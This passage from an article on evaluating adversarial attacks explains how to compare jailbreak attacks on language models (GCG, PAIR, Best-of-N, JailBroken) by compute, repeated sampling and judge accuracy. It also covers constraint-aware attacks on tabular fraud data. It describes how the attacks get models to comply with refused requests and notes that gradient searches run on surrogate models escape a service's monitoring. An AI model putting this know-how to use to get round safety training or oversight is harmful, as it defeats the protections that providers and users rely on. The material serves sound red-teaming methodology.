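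- **Computing budget:** the maximum and average per image, with forward and backward passes listed separately and every restart included.
- **Code version:** the version of each attack and library, and every setting that differs from the default.
- **Seeds:** the seeds themselves, the number of runs, and whether the result is an average, the best run or a combination of several.
- **Per-image results:** the identity of each image, whether the network classified it correctly without an attack, and whether each attack broke it.
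- **Tuning data:** the images and networks used for tuning, and the number of variants tried.

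## Comparing attacks on text and tabular data

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Most attacks on these models are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model complies with when attacked.

### Why computation replaces the perturbation limit

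In an image, an attacker can raise a colour value by 8/255, but in text they can only swap one token for another, and a single swap may change the meaning completely. Counting changed tokens, as ℓ0 counts changed pixels, is useful only if the attacker has to stay close to an original text. Usually there is no such text, because someone at a chat window can write almost anything. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox of 12 attacks, gives this as the reason limits on distance are of little use for language models. A fair comparison has to limit the attacker's effort instead.

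The toolbox records three measures of effort for every attack: forward passes, elapsed time and FLOPs. It also separates the work of finding a prompt from the work of sampling answers to it. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an attacker can send the same prompt many times and get different answers. The Best-of-N attack relies mainly on this repeated sampling, with small random changes to the request. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) puts most of its effort into finding the prompt, using gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the request. The distinction matters when the target is a monitored service, because its operator can see the sampling but not a gradient search run on a surrogate model.

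*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured both kinds of work on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A 256-token answer took 3.8 TFLOPs (one TFLOP is 10¹² operations). The last column below leaves out the small, one-off computation needed to process the prompt.

| Attack | One search step (TFLOPs) | Answers for the same computation |
|---|---|---|
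| PAIR | 97 | 26 |
| BEAST | 220 | 58 |
| GCG | 330 | 87 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 1,400 | 370 |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 420 |

Text inputs also have to be valid. A tokenizer splits text into tokens by fixed rules, so an attack that edits tokens directly can produce a sequence that no typed text would produce. Older code checked only the added string, so it missed tokens that merge where that string meets the rest of the conversation. *AdversariaLLM* reports that fixing this and other token-handling errors raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models.

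### Counting FLOPs across several models

A jailbreak attack may use a target model, a helper model that rewrites the request, and a judge model that classifies answers as harmful or not. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts the FLOPs of every model the attack uses. A forward pass takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass counts as twice a forward pass.

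Suppose the target and the helper each have 10 billion parameters and the judge has 5 billion. A gradient attack tests 100 candidate prompts of 100 tokens at each step, while a second attack has the helper write a new prompt. One step of each then takes this many TFLOPs:

| Work in one step | Gradient attack | Helper attack |
|---|---|---|
| Test 100 candidates of 100 tokens | 200 | 0 |
| Compute one gradient (forward and backward) | 6 | 0 |
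| Run the helper on 500 tokens | 0 | 10 |
| Get an answer of 200 tokens from the target | 4 | 4 |
| Run the judge on 500 tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 215 | 19 |

If the gradient attack succeeds after 4 steps and the helper attack after 20, the gradient attack uses more than twice as much compute (860 TFLOPs versus 380), even though it looks five times as efficient when measured by the number of answers it needs.

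A FLOP count can also leave out work done earlier. As the N-gram paper points out, a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs, and some published attacks start from prompts that took effort to find. Anyone comparing attacks should report which ones start from such prompts.

### Whether the order changes with the unit

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of accounting to three attacks on ten models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. GCG tests 128 candidates per step, PAIR uses a helper model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite the request, and JailBroken puts the request into a randomly chosen ready-made template. Each attack had at most ten steps per request and stopped as soon as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flagged an answer. All runs were repeated with ten random seeds on two sets of harmful requests.

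These are some results on the larger set, HarmBench, with 200 requests. The last three columns give the average computation per request, in TFLOPs, at the first step limit where the attack succeeded on at least half the requests.

| Target | GCG, success in 10 steps | PAIR | JailBroken | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
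| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO) | 52% | 75% | 67% | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | never | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The order of the attacks changes when they are compared by computation instead of steps. PAIR had the highest success rate after ten steps on the middle three models, but JailBroken needed the least computation to reach a 50% success rate on all nine models that faced all three attacks. However, the first comparison uses success at the end of the run, while the second uses the point where half the requests succeed. An attacker who wants nearly every request to succeed on Qwen3 4B might still prefer PAIR. Testing this would require running JailBroken for more steps, until it had used as much computation as PAIR.

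The choice of attack also affects which model looks safer. Qwen3 4B SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with additional safety training. It resisted PAIR better than the original, but GCG succeeded on 67% of requests against it, compared with 36% against the original.

The absolute numbers may be unreliable. Ehghaghi and colleagues say that the judge processes about 2,000 tokens per step, which would take 32 TFLOPs, but JailBroken reached 50% on the smallest model with 8.2 TFLOPs in total. They may have meant 2,000 characters, which is roughly 500 tokens of English and would take 8 TFLOPs.

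If so, the judge accounts for nearly all of JailBroken's compute on the smallest model, where an answer takes only about 0.25 TFLOPs. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied GCG's compute by 20 but JailBroken's by only 2.8, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude, as one of their main findings, that size protects a model mainly against compute-heavy attacks. By their formulas, however, both attacks seem to have needed about one step on the small model and two on the large one, so JailBroken's compute grew less mainly because the judge uses the same amount whatever the target. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence for their conclusion, since GCG's fell from 99% to 73% and JailBroken's only to 94%.

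A person attacking a model can read its answers without a judge, so testers should list the judge's computation separately. The results are also weak evidence of how well GCG works when it runs for hundreds of steps, as it often does in research.

### One attempt against hundreds

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that when p = 1%, the attack succeeds on 1% of requests with one attempt, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400.

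Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, which reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first attack sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392. GCG ran for 500 steps, but the comparison sampled only one answer to its final prompt. A fairer comparison would have sampled answers to 392 of the prompts GCG produced along the way.

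Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models and took 49 answers per request under every setting. The success rate with one attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate with 49 attempts rose as the settings made the answers more random. Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. One always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the rest, so the attacker succeeds on 20% of requests however many attempts they make. The other complies with every request 20% of the time, so an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds on 89% of requests.

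They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks reported 88% for the best one on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Generating 50 answers with a model of about this size takes around 190 TFLOPs, less than a single GCG step. A new attack should therefore have to beat simply repeating the request with the same amount of computation.

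### When the judge decides who wins

An image classifier's label shows whether an attack worked, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the model's answer is harmful. People can't read thousands of answers, so researchers use a judge model to decide. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall), and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models had precisions of 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

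If half of a set of answers are harmful, the success rate measured by a judge is 50% × recall / precision. For the same answers, this is 58% with the classifier and between 3% and 4% with the chat model that has the lowest recall. Two attacks therefore cannot be compared if they were scored by different judges.

Using the same judge for both attacks doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge can make different errors on different kinds of answers. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

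reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. In their example, the true rate is 50% on two target models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one model it flags 76% of successes and 16% of failures, which gives 46%. On the other it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The same formula applies to two attacks on one model. Attacks that add strings of nonsense, for instance, may produce more garbled answers that a judge wrongly flags.

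False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate much more when the attack gets repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on about 40% of requests with 50 attempts at each, and on 98% with 400.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in real attacks. It ran five attacks on four models, used one judge to select answers that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By its counts, 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The paper also gives the harmful share as 78%, but that conflicts with its remark that the least harmful rating was the most common. Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. They would do better on a full set of answers, because the first judge had already removed the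 obvious refusals from this one.

On one model, Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, Best-of-N had the lowest. But this correction assumes that the attacker stops at the first flagged answer. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, an attacker who collects ten flagged answers has a 92% chance that at least one is harmful. The corrected rate may therefore understate Best-of-N's strength, and the researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request.

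Requiring several judges to agree helps only partly. *MT-JailBench* (2026) rescored attacks that span a whole conversation, counting a success only if three judges agreed. Scores for two attacks, FITD and CoA, fell the most because their original judges had been lenient. Part of the apparent gap between attacks therefore came from the judging. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

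The best safeguard is to have people label a sample of answers for each attack and each target, including answers that the judge did not flag. Testers should also save every answer so that others can score them again, but if the attack stopped at the first flagged answer, a second judge can score only the answers produced up to that point. Testers should check the requests too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from one study and found only one that would clearly break the provider's policy if answered. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how success varies across the variants of an attack, since a single figure may describe an unusually good or bad variant.

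### Tabular data and rules between columns

Tabular data, such as loan applications, has numbers that an attacker can change slightly, so norms still work to some extent. But many small changes produce impossible records. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested what happens when an evaluation takes this into account at different stages. Their main attack was CAPGD, a version of PGD for tabular data, with ten steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 after rescaling the columns. They compared four procedures:

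- **A:** run the attack and ignore the rules.
- **B:** run the same attack, then discard impossible records.
- **C1:** repair the record after every step so that it obeys the main rules.
- **C2:** do the same, but also freeze the columns that a real attacker could not alter, such as credit-bureau records.

They then counted the valid records for which the attack changed the prediction of a small neural network. These are averages over three random seeds:

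| Dataset | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The large difference on the loan data comes mainly from one formula, which determines the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. A loan of 12,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 398.57. An ordinary attack changes the amount and the instalment separately, so they almost never satisfy the formula afterwards, and the filter discards nearly every record. If the repaired attack raises the amount to 12,600, it then sets the instalment to 418.50, so the record stays valid and the next step can continue from it. Clipping image perturbations to a cap only after the attack has finished fails for a similar reason.

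Freezing columns raised the count from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it gives the attacker less freedom, because it stopped the attack from producing invalid records. C1 repaired only the instalment formula, and about a quarter of its successful records broke some other rule, for example by having more open accounts than accounts in total. Judging by the shares that Zeng and colleagues report, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions in both cases, so changing the frozen columns had hardly helped it. On the online payments, by contrast, the network relied heavily on columns that a fraudster can't alter, and freezing them removed nearly all the successes.

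The counts include every changed prediction, so they don't directly measure fraud. Some may be reliable borrowers whom the attack made look risky, which no applicant would want. The repair also comes after the check on perturbation size, so a repaired instalment may end up slightly beyond the limit. Finally, the attack could never change a category such as card type, though a real fraudster could use a different card. The data stores the card type as a one in one column and zeros in the others. A change of 0.1 can't make another column the largest, so the repair restores the original type.

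Filtering afterwards can also distort a ranking of models. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on three models for the online payments and scored how well each still ranked fraudulent payments above legitimate ones, with 1 as the best score:

| Model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.037 | 0.548 |

The order reverses completely, but the filtered scores probably reflect the models' ordinary performance more than their robustness. When CAPGD attacked the neural network on this dataset, none of the changed records was valid, so filtering should have left nothing to score. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless report 0.433, the same score the network gets without an attack. Their code probably restored the original record wherever the attack produced an invalid one.
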